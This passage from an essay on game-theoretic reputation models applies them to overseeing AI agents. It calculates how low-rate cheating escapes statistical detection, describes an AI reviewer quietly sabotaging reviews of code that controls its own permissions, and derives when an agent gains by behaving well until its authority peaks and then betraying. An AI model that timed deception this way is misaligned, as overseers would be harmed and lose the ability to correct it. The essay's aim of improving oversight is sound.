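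The guarantee also requires that people keep getting evidence about the agent. Mailath and Samuelson analyze a purchase game with the same payoffs as the trust game, in which a customer who refuses to buy learns nothing about the firm. Even with some chance that the firm is committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which no one ever buys and the firm gets 0, because customers never see evidence that could change their expectations.

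Observers may also have evidence about an agent's type that doesn't come from its conduct. In another variant that Mailath and Samuelson discuss, customers see the firm's effort exactly and also receive a separate clue to its type in every period. A strategic firm can still gain from behaving well if the clues are weak enough, even though many of them together would identify it beyond reasonable doubt. Once customers expect it to slack, good conduct surprises them and revives its reputation. If the clue is right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77. The guarantee falls to barely above 1 at 70 per cent accuracy, and from about 78 per cent it is worth nothing.

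*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) casts doubt on how much of this holds outside the model. It lets observers be slightly wrong about the record that a committed agent would produce. For example, people may treat a brief rise in prices as evidence against a central bank's commitment to low inflation, although even a committed bank cannot prevent every supply shock. Suppose customers think that a committed firm would get good results 91 per cent of the time, when constant high effort yields only 90. No firm can then match that record. Vong proves that in every equilibrium a patient strategic firm earns at most what it could have earned if everyone had known it was strategic. If high effort yields good results 90 per cent of the time and low effort 80 per cent, its payoff falls from nearly 2 to 1.

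The size of the error doesn't affect this conclusion, as long as the imagined record lies outside the range that the firm can produce. An error inside that range does much less damage. If the committed firm works hard only part of the time and customers slightly overestimate how often, a strategic firm can match their estimate by working hard slightly more often, and still build a reputation. The large profits that the firm earns in Fudenberg and Levine's result therefore depend on observers having a realistic idea of what honest work looks like. Observers might well expect too much of an unfamiliar kind of agent.

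### How long exposure takes

Cripps and colleagues prove that the date T exists but do not estimate it, and it depends on the game. As an example, suppose good results follow honest acts 90 per cent of the time and dishonest acts 80 per cent of the time. Observers start with even odds that the agent is honest, and they know how often a strategic agent would cheat. The table shows roughly how long they need to reach odds of 99 to 1 that the agent is strategic, when it is in fact strategic and cheats at random at a fixed rate.

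| Share of acts that are dishonest | Good results | Evidence per period (relative entropy) | Periods to reach 99 to 1 | Dishonest acts by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0.044 | 100 | 100 |
| One in two | 85% | 0.012 | 380 | 190 |
| One in ten | 89% | 0.00054 | 8,500 | 850 |
| One in a hundred | 89.9% | 0.0000055 | 830,000 | 8,300 |

The calculation divides ln 99, about 4.6, by the evidence that an average period provides. That evidence is the relative entropy between the strategic agent's results and an honest agent's. If x is the share of dishonest acts, it is approximately

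x² × (0.9 − 0.8)² / (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = x² / 18

when x is small. An agent that cheats a tenth as often thus provides about a hundredth as much evidence per period. It stays hidden about a hundred times as long, and gets away with about ten times as many dishonest acts.

Observers need a hundred times as many periods to detect an agent that cheats a tenth as often. This is because the extra bad results from cheating grow in proportion to the number of periods, while the spread due to luck grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Over 100 periods, an honest agent has about 10 bad results, give or take 3. An agent that cheats one time in ten has about 11, which no one could distinguish from bad luck. Over 8,500 periods, the honest agent has about 850 bad results, give or take 28, while the cheating agent has about 935, so the gap is three times the spread.

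These figures are typical, but chance makes them vary a good deal. After 8,500 periods, about one in fifteen agents that cheat at this rate would still seem more likely honest than not, based on their records.

The assumption that observers know the agent's strategy matters even more. The theorem's definition of equilibrium includes it, but real observers may be wrong about the strategy. Suppose they expect any strategic agent to cheat all the time, and so to get good results 80 per cent of the time. An agent that cheats one time in ten gets good results 89 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the honest rate than to 80 per cent. So its reputation rises instead of falling, and after about 160 periods observers put the odds that it is honest at 99 to 1. Any agent that cheats less than 45 per cent of the time would gain from this mistake. A check calibrated on blatant misconduct can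 therefore make a subtle offender look more trustworthy the longer the check runs.

Observers can shorten the wait by pooling their records. If 100 overseers each supervise a copy of the same AI system and share their results, they need about 85 periods each to accumulate the 8,500 results. By then the copies will have committed about 850 dishonest acts. If the overseers kept separate records and each waited for the same level of confidence, the copies would commit about 85,000 dishonest acts. Pooling works this well only if the copies share the same goals and their results are independent. A faulty tool that spoiled every copy's work in the same week would add many bad results but very little information about honesty.

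Fewer honest mistakes would also speed up detection. Suppose bad results followed honest acts 1 per cent of the time and dishonest acts 11 per cent, keeping the gap at 10 percentage points. Exposing an agent that cheats one time in ten would then take about 1,200 periods instead of 8,500, because each bad result would be stronger evidence of cheating.

The theorem does not show how fast trust falls in calendar time, since 8,500 periods take about 23 years at one result a day and six days at one a minute. It also does not limit the harm done before exposure. In the example, 850 dishonest acts cause only about 85 extra bad results, which might be trivial if each is a spoiled meal and disastrous if each is a failed safety check. The agent has little reason to fear exposure that far away, since with a discount factor of 0.999, all the periods after 8,500 together get about one five-thousandth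 of the weight it gives to all periods.

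## Reputations that are rebuilt, replaced or forgotten

In most of the models so far, the agent's type never changes and observers forget nothing. Relaxing either assumption produces patterns other than a single late betrayal or a slow decline, as does changing who is tempted to cheat or how evidence reaches the observers.

### When the type can change unseen

A government may become more or less trustworthy when its ministers change, and outsiders may not know. Phelan (2006) models this in *Public trust and government betrayal*. In each period, many households decide whether to produce goods. The government then either taxes output at a moderate rate or confiscates all of it, and everyone sees which. A trustworthy government always sets the moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. The government's type can change at any time without households noticing.

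Phelan shows that if there is any chance, however small, that a government's type will change, even a patient opportunistic government in this model will sometimes confiscate. If types never changed, it would never confiscate, because one confiscation would end trust for good. When types can change, an opportunistic government must be unpredictable, at least until it has regained full trust. If opportunistic governments always behaved well, households would keep producing even after a confiscation, so a government would lose nothing by confiscating. If they always confiscated, a single period of restraint would convince households that the government's type had changed, and a government would give up little by holding back soon after a confiscation, when few households produce.

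The trust game's payoffs make this concrete. Suppose there are many observers in each period, the agent has a 1 per cent chance per period of switching type in either direction, and its discount factor is 0.96. After a betrayal, the reputation is 0.01, the chance that the agent has just become trustworthy. While the reputation is below one half, some observers trust the agent and others don't, so the overall chance of honour must be exactly one half. Each honoured period then doubles the reputation, apart from a small adjustment for unseen switches:

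new p = 0.98 × 2p + 0.01.

| Good periods since the last betrayal | Reputation | Share of observers who trust | Chance that a strategic agent betrays | Overall chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
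| 6 or more | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

During the recovery, betrayals are as irregular as tails in a series of coin tosses. Full trust returns after five good periods in a row, which takes 62 periods on average. A strategic agent then betrays at once, because further good conduct cannot earn it more trust. An agent that honours trust a sixth time in a row must therefore be trustworthy, and from then on the only danger is an unseen switch.

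A betrayal after a long calm looks just like the late betrayal in the earlier models, but it has a different cause. The good record was genuine, and the agent's type changed afterward, as might happen when a developer puts a new model behind a familiar product. Studying the record more closely would not have helped anyone predict the betrayal.

Rarer switches make full trust much harder to regain. If the chance of a switch is one in a million, full trust requires 18 good periods in a row, and such a run takes about half a million periods on average to occur. Yet nearly half of the observers still trust the agent immediately after a betrayal, because they expect it to honour trust half the time.

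Phelan points out that countries which often break their promises have long stable periods between crises and regain public trust only gradually. The model doesn't explain why trust sometimes falls before a betrayal. Phelan conjectures that trust would fall beforehand if households could see that the government was about to need money badly. The prediction of erratic betrayal also requires that behaviour depend only on the current reputation. Phelan describes another equilibrium in which households refuse to produce for a fixed time after a confiscation, then all produce again, and the government behaves well from then on.

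When monitoring is noisy, the possibility that an agent has been replaced without observers knowing can preserve a reputation that would otherwise disappear. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson study this case in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* and derive a minimum payoff for the agent that holds after any history, however bad.

In the product game from the previous section, results are good 90 per cent of the time after high effort and 80 per cent after low effort. Suppose a new firm has a one in 100,000 chance of taking over each period, and 1 per cent of newcomers are committed to high effort. The firm's reputation can then never fall below one in ten million, because a committed newcomer may have just arrived. From that floor, a firm that works hard faces, on average, at most about 1,500 periods of distrust. If its discount factor is 0.9999, including the risk of replacement, it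 is guaranteed a payoff of about 1.70 per period at any point in its life, compared with 1 for a firm that everyone knew to be strategic.

This firm can always rebuild its reputation, unlike a firm whose type is permanent. But it has to be patient enough for rebuilding to be worthwhile, and at a discount factor of 0.999 the guaranteed payoff is no more than 1. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson's conditions hold in particular when the parties interact very frequently, because each period of rebuilding then reduces the firm's overall payoff only slightly.

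### When observers have short memories

Forgetting also lets an agent start again, even if its type never changes. Suppose observers can see only the last five periods and don't know how long the agent has been active. A betrayal exposes the agent only while observers can still see that betrayal. After that, the agent's record looks just like the commitment type's.

The result is a cycle much like the one in Phelan's model. While a betrayal is still visible, a strategic agent honours trust half the time, and a growing share of observers trust it as the betrayal gets older. When its visible record is clean, everyone trusts it and it betrays them all. It takes 62 periods on average to build a clean record and one to spend it, so at any given time a strategic agent has a clean record with a probability of 1/63. If 2 per cent of agents are trustworthy, an observer who sees a clean record puts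 the chance of a trustworthy agent at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/63) ≈ 0.56,

which is enough to justify trust.

The observers who trust the agent while it rebuilds its reputation know exactly what kind of agent it is. They break even on average because it honours their trust half the time, and they have no reason to care that they are helping it build a record that will mislead later observers.

A longer memory slows the cycle. With ten visible periods, a strategic agent betrays a fully trusting crowd once every 2,047 periods on average, compared with once every 63 when five are visible. An archive that the agent doesn't know about would be even more useful. In the five-period example, a strategic agent never honours trust six times in a row, so six good periods in a row would prove that an agent is trustworthy. But an agent that knew about the archive would lengthen its cycle.

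Summaries can also hide the timing of betrayals. Suppose an agent betrays in every fifth period, and observers see only a tally of its last five actions. The tally always shows one betrayal, so an observer who doesn't know when it happened puts the chance of a betrayal this time at one in five, and trusts the agent. With a dated record, the observer would see that the last four periods were good and that the next betrayal was due. The tally lets the agent keep betraying at a steady rate without ever having to rebuild its reputation.

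### When every type is tempted

An agent can also recover from a betrayal that everyone remembers if even the most trustworthy agents sometimes betray, as in Pei's game. A seller in this game gets 1 from betraying a buyer's trust and 1 − θ from honouring it, where θ is the seller's private cost of high effort, so a seller with a lower θ gains less by cheating. Buyers trust a seller when the chance of high effort is at least γ, the cutoff c/(b + c) derived earlier.

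The least-tempted seller that buyers consider possible determines how much the others can gain from hiding their type. If θ₁ is that seller's cost, Pei's result implies that the most a very patient seller with cost θ can earn per period is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁) / (1 − γθ₁).

Suppose buyers' gains and losses are equal, so γ = 1/2. A seller with θ = 0.5 can then earn at most 0.5 per period if buyers know its cost. If they think its cost might be as low as 0.4, it can earn up to 0.56, and if they think it might be as low as 0.2, up to 0.67. For a seller this patient, these limits don't depend on how rare the least-tempted sellers are, as long as buyers don't rule them out. The least-tempted seller gains nothing from the uncertainty, since its payoff under the formula is 1 − θ₁, the same as if buyers knew its cost.

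To earn these payoffs, sellers alternate between building their reputations and exploiting them. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the least-tempted seller sometimes honours trust and sometimes betrays it, and more tempted sellers do the same but betray more often. Suppose the least-tempted seller honours trust 60 per cent of the time and a more tempted one 40 per cent. A betrayal then multiplies the odds that the seller is the least-tempted type by 2/3 and an honoured sale multiplies them by 3/2, so one honoured sale offsets one betrayal. When buyers are nearly certain that a more tempted seller is the least-tempted type, that seller always betrays them, because its reputation is then most valuable to exploit.

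Milking still reveals information, so it cannot go on forever. The learning phase is eventually followed by a settled phase in which buyers learn nothing more and no seller profits from its hidden type. The learning phase lasts longer if the seller is more patient, if the lowest possible cost is smaller, or if buyers are more willing to trust.

Pei also calculates how often each type honours trust in the equilibria that are best for a patient seller. In the long run, all types except the most and least tempted honour it a fraction γ of the time. The least tempted type does so at least that often, and the most tempted at most that often. If buyers would lose as much from low effort as they gain from high effort, the types in between cheat half the time. If buyers would lose nine times as much, those types cheat one time in ten. Because this rate depends on how much cheating buyers will tolerate,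 an observer can't use it to work out which of these types is more tempted.

These are the most profitable outcomes for the seller, but Pei's model does not guarantee any of them. It also has equilibria in which sellers earn nothing because no one trusts them.

### Good news and bad news

In the noisy games of the previous section, observers see a good or bad result every period. Sometimes, though, they learn only from rare events of one kind. A research laboratory builds its reputation through breakthroughs, and few people notice the months in between. An airline gets little credit for an ordinary flight but a lot of attention for a crash.

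*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) analyses a firm that can invest in the quality of its product. The firm's reputation is the market's belief about that quality. Quality persists for some time and depends on past investment, so the firm can become better or worse through its own choices and has no fixed type for the market to uncover. In the model, the kind of news the market receives determines whether a good reputation encourages effort or complacency.

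Suppose only a high-quality firm can produce a breakthrough, so a breakthrough raises a firm's reputation to 1. A firm with a reputation of 0.3 then gains 0.7, while a firm with a reputation of 0.95 gains only 0.05. A firm therefore has less to gain from investing as its reputation improves. In equilibrium, it invests when its reputation is low and stops when its reputation is high. Without another breakthrough, its reputation gradually falls until investing is worthwhile again. In the long run, the firm's starting reputation makes no difference.

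Now suppose only a low-quality firm can have a breakdown, which lowers its reputation to 0. The firm with a reputation of 0.95 has far more to lose than the firm with 0.3, so incentives rise with reputation, and a well-regarded firm keeps investing while a badly regarded one gives up. Early luck can have lasting effects, because a firm that has suffered a breakdown may never find it worthwhile to rebuild its reputation. The model also has many possible equilibria, which differ in how good a firm's reputation must be before it invests. If the market expects a firm with a middling reputation to invest, the firm's reputation grows as long as no breakdown occurs, which gives it more to protect.

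An overseer who mainly celebrates successes should therefore worry most about agents with excellent records. One who mainly investigates failures can expect better conduct from those agents, but has little hold over an agent whose reputation is already poor. (This assumes that the agent can't hide its failures or invent successes.)

### When the agent can inflate its results

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can manipulate its own record. The main example is a startup that reports its performance to an investor. An unviable startup has weaker underlying performance than a viable one, but can pay to raise its figures to the viable level, for instance by subsidising customers. The investor sees only a noisy record and occasionally gets a chance to withdraw.

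The investor withdraws if the startup's reputation, here the probability that it is viable, falls below a cutoff. An unviable startup that is patient enough saves its money when its reputation is very good, because the investor is unlikely to leave soon. It fakes more as its reputation worsens, and fakes most at the cutoff. Below the cutoff, it gradually gives up faking.

The investor's expected performance is p + (1 − p) × s, where p is the startup's reputation and s is how much an unviable startup fakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The chance that trust is honoured in the trust game has the same form. The table gives approximate values for Ekmekci and colleagues' numerical example, which sets a viable startup's performance at 100 per cent.

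| Reputation | How much an unviable startup fakes | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.64 | 0.3 | 76% |
| 0.44 (the cutoff) | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.37 | 0 | 37% |

The investor should therefore expect better figures from a startup about to lose its funding than from one with an excellent reputation. Good results do little to reassure the investor at that stage, because an unviable startup would produce nearly the same ones. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork all reported impressive results shortly before investors lost confidence. These three well-known failures illustrate the mechanism but can't show how common it is. An impatient startup never fakes results in this model, so its expected performance falls with its reputation.

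A more accurate performance measure does not always help the investor. A precise measure would soon expose an unviable startup that did not fake its results, so such a startup fakes more. When the investor has frequent chances to withdraw and the noise becomes very small, faking removes nearly all the useful information from the record. The investor then does no better than with no record, and would prefer a moderately noisy measure. Slower decisions can also help, because a startup in less immediate danger has less reason to fake.

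This is consistent with the earlier finding that exact observation exposes a betrayal at once, because observers in the trust game see the action itself, whereas the investor sees only the figures, however precise they are. Auditing how the startup got its figures would be a different remedy from measuring them more accurately. In the model, faked performance has no value to the investor, although in practice customers won with subsidies may stay. Ekmekci and colleagues report the same pattern of behaviour when the investor's payoff depends partly on what the startup does.

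| Changed assumption | Pattern | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Type can change unseen, actions visible | Erratic betrayal and slow recovery | Clusters of betrayals, long calm spells, and sudden betrayals after a genuine good record |
| A newcomer can take over unseen, results noisy | Reputation never disappears for good | Trust that can return even after a very bad record |
| Only recent actions visible | Cycles of rebuilding and exploitation | Clean runs no longer than the visible record, each ending in a betrayal |
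| Every type tempted | Building and milking by turns, until learning stops | Repeated betrayals at a rate set by the observers' stakes |
| Only good news arrives | Effort at low reputation, coasting at high | Breakthroughs followed by neglect, then renewed effort |
| Only bad news arrives | Effort at high reputation, surrender at low | Steady good work, or a breakdown with no recovery |
| Agent can inflate its results | Most faking near the point of dismissal | Improving figures shortly before a collapse |

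## Why incentives to perform fade as beliefs settle

In most of the models so far, an agent exploits its good reputation because it gains from doing what the observers don't want. An agent with no hostile aims can also do worse work as its record grows, simply because it dislikes effort. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999, written in 1982) gives the standard account of this. Managers work hard to influence what employers think of their ability, and ease off once employers have largely made up their minds.

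### A manager of unknown ability

In each period, a manager produces

output = ability + effort + noise.

Employers see only the output. Neither they nor the manager knows the manager's ability, and both start with the same rough estimate of it. Employers compete for managers and pay in advance, so the wage equals the output they expect, which is estimated ability plus expected effort. Because the wage doesn't depend on this period's output, the manager's only reason to work is that good output now raises the estimate of ability, and with it all later wages.

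After each period, employers subtract the effort they expected from the output and treat the rest as evidence of ability:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (output − expected effort − old estimate).

The weight w on the newest observation depends on how much employers already know. The precision of a quantity is one divided by its variance, so precise information is information that varies little. If h is the precision of the first estimate and k the precision of the noise, the weight on observation number t is

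w = k / (h + t × k).

With both precisions equal to 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, falling to 1/21 at the twentieth observation. If output exceeds expectations by 2 in the first period, the estimate of ability rises by 1. The same surprise in the twentieth period raises it by less than 0.1.

An extra unit of effort in the first period therefore adds 1/2 to the second period's wage. It adds 1/3 to the third period's wage and 1/4 to the fourth's, because later evidence dilutes the effect without removing it. In general, one more unit of effort in period t is worth

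δ/(t + 1) + δ²/(t + 2) + δ³/(t + 3) + …

to the manager, where δ is the discount factor. (Holmstrom's published condition for fixed ability starts this sum one period too early, an error that Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects without changing the conclusions.) Every term shrinks as t grows, so the manager makes less and less effort, and in the limit makes none.

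Effort is at its efficient level when one more unit would cost the manager as much as the added output is worth. The table uses an efficient level of 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a cost per extra unit that rises in proportion to the effort already made. In the last two columns, the manager's ability can also change a little each period.

| Period | Weight on the new result, fixed ability | Effort, fixed ability | Weight, changing ability | Effort, changing ability |
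|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

A manager of fixed ability works 50% harder than is efficient in the first period, but only a third as hard as is efficient in the twentieth. The early overwork gains the manager no advantage, because employers expect it and allow for it. But if the manager did only the efficient amount of work in the first period, output would be 0.56 lower than expected, and employers would attribute the shortfall to low ability. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

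### When effort persists

Effort persists if ability keeps changing, because employers never finish learning about it. Old results gradually become irrelevant, and the weight employers put on the newest result settles above zero. In the table, each period's random change in ability has a tenth of the variance of the noise in output. The weight then stops falling at about 0.27, and effort settles at 0.71. Under the same assumptions, halving the variance of the noise would raise long-run effort to 0.76, because employers would learn more from each result.

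When the manager's ability changes over time, effort at the start is 1.14 instead of 1.56, because a good first impression is worth less to the manager if employers will soon discount it as out of date.

Holmstrom was responding to the economist Eugene Fama, who had argued that the labour market would discipline managers without explicit incentive contracts. When managers' ability changes over time, their effort approaches the efficient level as their discount factor approaches 1. The effort of less patient managers always falls short of that level in the long run, and it falls close to zero if their ability hardly changes.

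The steady decline also depends on effort and ability each adding separately to output. Holmstrom finds that if output is effort multiplied by ability, managers with a high reputation work too much and those with a low reputation too little. In *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017), where effort helps only skilled workers succeed, effort rises over time and then falls.

Approaching retirement also weakens incentives, because the manager has few future wages left to influence. If the manager in the table retires after period 20, effort is only 0.24 in period 19 and zero in period 20, even with changing ability. A decline in effort near the end of a career is weak evidence that beliefs have settled, since a short horizon would reduce effort even if they had not.

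### Executives and fund managers

If career incentives fade, employers should replace them with pay that depends on results. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, derive the contract that best combines incentives from career concerns and pay, and predict that explicit rewards should be strongest for workers close to retirement. They find support for this prediction in how chief executives' pay relates to their companies' stock-market performance. Rosen (1990), in *Contracts and the Market for Executives*, reviews the wider literature and also concludes that pay depends more on current performance as a career progresses.

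Some other evidence points the opposite way. In *Pay, Performance, and Turnover of Bank CEOs*, Barro and Barro studied CEOs of large American commercial banks from 1982 to 1987 and found that pay responded less to performance as executives gained experience. Holmstrom's model can accommodate this too, because employers who already know an executive's ability have less reason to revise the salary after one good year. A change in pay may reward the past year's effort or reflect a revised estimate of ability, and with experience the first part should grow while the second shrinks. The overall trend in how pay responds to performance is therefore a poor test of whether career incentives fade.

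Executives also do not clearly neglect their work once they have little career left. Murphy and Gibbons (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in chief executives' last years in office. Murphy and Gibbons had expected the executives to cut this long-term investment, since their bonuses depended on current earnings.

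Mutual fund returns are public, so researchers can look more closely at how employers judge young and old managers. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 1994, a total of 1,320 manager-years. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he or she lost a fund and then either disappeared from the industry database or reappeared in charge of less money. This happened in 15.5 per cent of manager-years.

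Returns ten percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger. For managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. For older managers, the two effects were small and did not differ significantly.

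The younger managers were accordingly more cautious. A manager ten years below the average age held a mix of industries about 11 per cent closer to that of similar funds. A manager ten years above it took about 7 per cent more risk from individual holdings, as opposed to the market as a whole. Employers seem to have encouraged this caution, since young managers who made unusual industry choices were more likely to lose their jobs than their funds' poor returns would explain.

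These results fit the idea that employers gradually learn about ability, but Chevalier and Ellison acknowledge that older managers might instead have become entrenched in their jobs. Older managers are also the ones employers chose to keep, so their reputations may be high enough to survive a bad year. Barro and Barro found that experience made no difference to how strongly a bank executive's departure depended on performance. The evidence is weakest on effort, which no one observed in either industry. If young fund managers work harder, one might expect them to earn better returns, but Chevalier and Ellison describe their own evidence for this as fairly weak. Their study is therefore better evidence that the pressure to perform fades than that effort does.

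### Telling slackness from hostile exploitation

A manager who eases off and a strategic agent exploiting its reputation can leave much the same record, with good early results followed by worse ones. They respond to a similar change in incentives, because once observers' beliefs have settled, a single lapse does little to change them. The cases differ in what observers don't know. In Holmstrom's model, neither the manager nor employers know the manager's ability, but employers correctly predict how much effort to expect. Their estimate of ability approaches the truth, and they pay a slack manager what the work is worth. In the noisy reputation models, observers are unsure of the agent's aims, which the agent itself knows, and those who still partly trust a strategic agent expect better conduct than they will get.

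An employer who wrongly expects full effort from an experienced manager will mistake reduced effort for a loss of ability. A declining record may reflect lower ability, less effort or hostile aims, and nobody can tell which from the results alone.

An observer can learn more from where failures occur than from how many there are. A slack agent saves effort where effort is most burdensome to it, while a hostile one fails where failure serves its aims. Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 pieces of code, including 50 sensitive ones that control what the system itself is allowed to do. A careful review fails 10 per cent of the time. A hostile system that reviews the other 950 pieces carefully but spoils all 50 sensitive reviews produces about 145 failures. A slack system that fails 14.5 per cent of the time on everything produces the same total, but only about 7 of its failures are in sensitive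 reviews. If the hostile system spoiled just one in five of the sensitive reviews, it would still have about 14 failures among them, compared with 5 or 6 for a slack system with the same overall record.

This test requires observers to guess which tasks matter to the agent, so they need some idea of its aims. Both kinds of agent have reason to neglect work that no one can easily check, so observers must also compare the tasks that matter to the agent with other tasks that are equally hard to check.

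The severity of the failures matters too. In Holmstrom's model, the worst a manager can do is make no effort, which leaves output at the level of ability plus luck. A hostile agent can do worse than that. A lazy reviewer overlooks faults already in the code, while a hostile one may add new faults, sometimes at considerable effort. (An incompetent one may add them too, though it has no reason to add them where they would benefit it.)

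Observers could also offer a modest reward for good results on the sensitive tasks. A slack agent should improve, since the reward replaces the career incentive it has lost. A hostile agent will improve only if it values the reward more than the harm it wants to do. An agent with weak hostile aims might pass this test, as might one that earns the reward on some tasks to protect its reputation for a more valuable opportunity.

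Renewed scrutiny is a less useful test because both kinds of agent respond to it. If new duties made employers as uncertain about an experienced manager as they were at the start, the manager's effort in the fixed-ability example would rise from about 0.3 back to 1.56. The unviable startup in the previous section likewise worked hardest when it was close to losing its funding.

Concealment doesn't prove hostility either. In another of Holmstrom's models, a manager chooses which investment projects to show the firm, and their outcomes reveal whether the manager is talented. Suppose employers think the manager has a 50 per cent chance of being talented, and a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time under a talented manager and 40 per cent under an untalented one. Success raises the estimate to 0.67 and failure lowers it to 0.25, but the average is still 0.5. If the manager's wage follows the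 estimate, investing makes the wage riskier without raising it on average. A manager who dislikes risk will therefore say that no worthwhile project turned up, and will prefer projects whose failure employers could blame on something else. An overseer who discovered this might easily suspect sabotage, although the manager wants only a steady income.

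## Growing authority as a reason to wait before betraying

In most of the models so far, an agent's stakes stayed the same or varied by chance. In practice, people give more responsibility to those who have handled a little of it well. A new employee starts on minor projects and may approve large payments a few years later. Each honest period raises the value of a later betrayal, so an agent that intends to betray someday has a reason to wait.

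### The waiting rule

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a trust game in which an overseer decides each period how much authority to give an agent, up to a fixed maximum. The agent earns an amount equal to its authority, a, if it honours trust, and x times as much if it betrays, which ends the relationship. Agents differ in x, which measures their temptation to betray, and only the agent knows its own x.

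If the agent's authority next period will be a′, it gains by waiting one more period before betraying when

a + δ × x × a′ > x × a.

The left side adds what the agent earns by cooperating now to the discounted value of betraying next period. Dividing by a gives a condition on growth:

a′ / a > (x − 1) / (δ × x).

In the basic trust game x is 2, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that expected no last encounter would honour trust for ever. With x = 20, the same agent would betray at once if its authority were never going to change, because honouring trust for ever would be worth only 10 times that authority. But it would wait if its authority were about to grow by more than 5.6 per cent, since (20 − 1)/(0.9 × 20) is about 1.056.

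The table follows this agent along a path on which authority doubles each period and then levels off at 32.

| Period | Authority | Value of betraying now | Value of honouring now and betraying next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 74 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 148 |
| 4 | 8 | 160 | 296 |
| 5 | 16 | 320 | 592 |
| 6 | 32 | 640 | 608 |
| 7 | 32 | 640 | 608 |

The agent behaves perfectly for five periods and betrays in the sixth, as soon as it reaches the ceiling. This plan is worth about 400 when valued from the start, compared with 20 for betraying in the first period and 381 for waiting until the seventh.

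The agent betrays when its authority stops growing for good, whatever level it has reached. With a ceiling of 8 it would betray in the fourth period, and with a ceiling of 1,024 in the eleventh. If growth tapered off, it would betray once the rate fell permanently below 5.6 per cent. A temporary pause need not trigger betrayal, because this agent would wait through up to ten periods of constant authority if its authority would then double once more.

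Taking authority away can provoke a betrayal too. An agent with x = 5 would honour trust forever if its authority stayed constant. But if it learned that its overseers were about to cut its authority permanently to less than four-ninths of its current level, it would do better to betray them first. Overseers who plan to demote an agent therefore have a reason not to announce it in advance.

### Starting small

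An overseer can also use the waiting rule against the agent. If authority rises slowly enough, an untrustworthy agent gains nothing by waiting, so it betrays while it can do little harm. Economists call this "starting small". Sobel's 1985 paper has a version in which loans grow gradually. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) analyse partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other and the two jointly decide how their stakes change. In these models, trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. A "trustworthy" partner here is one that values lasting cooperation more than what it could gain from betrayal, which is a weaker condition than being the commitment type.

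The table gives the maximum rate at which authority can rise for each of three untrustworthy agents with a discount factor of 0.9, and the time it takes to go from one thirty-second of full authority to full authority at that rate.

| Temptation (x) | Fastest growth at which the agent betrays at once | Periods to reach full authority |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% per period | 345 |
| 20 | 5.6% per period | 64 |
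| 40 | 8.3% per period | 43 |

Among untrustworthy agents, the least tempted are the hardest to expose, because they lose least by behaving well while they wait. Patient agents are harder still to expose, since even an extremely tempted agent will wait if its authority grows by a factor of more than 1/δ per period, where δ is its discount factor. If δ is 0.999 per week, authority would have to grow by less than about 0.1 per cent a week to prompt early betrayal, and the same total increase in authority would take about 67 years.

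An overseer who expands authority faster than the limit gives an untrustworthy agent a reason to wait before betraying, and learns nothing from its good behavior in the meantime. When authority doubles each period, trustworthy and untrustworthy agents behave identically for five periods, so the overseer still can't tell them apart when its exposure is greatest.

Overseers will also find it hard to keep to a slow schedule. Suppose that every untrustworthy agent would betray in the first period. An overseer who then sees an agent honour trust knows that it is trustworthy, and has no reason to keep raising its authority slowly. But an untrustworthy agent that foresees the jump in authority will wait for it. With x = 20, a jump from 1 to 32 makes waiting one period worth 577, compared with 20 for betraying at once.

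Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the overseer would never want to revise by skipping ahead or stalling. As the periods become very short, the schedules that pass this test and involve any trust at all converge on a single one. Authority starts low and climbs to its maximum, at a percentage rate that slows along the way. Untrustworthy agents betray at different times, the most tempted first. Their equations imply a simple formula for the starting level, as a share of full authority:

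starting share = q^(1 + L),

where q is the probability that the agent is trustworthy. L is the overseer's loss from a betrayal at full authority, measured as a multiple of what permanent honest cooperation at that level would be worth to the overseer.

| Probability that the agent is trustworthy | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.05% | practically nothing |
| 90% | 81% | 31% | 0.002% |
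| 99% | 98% | 90% | 36% |

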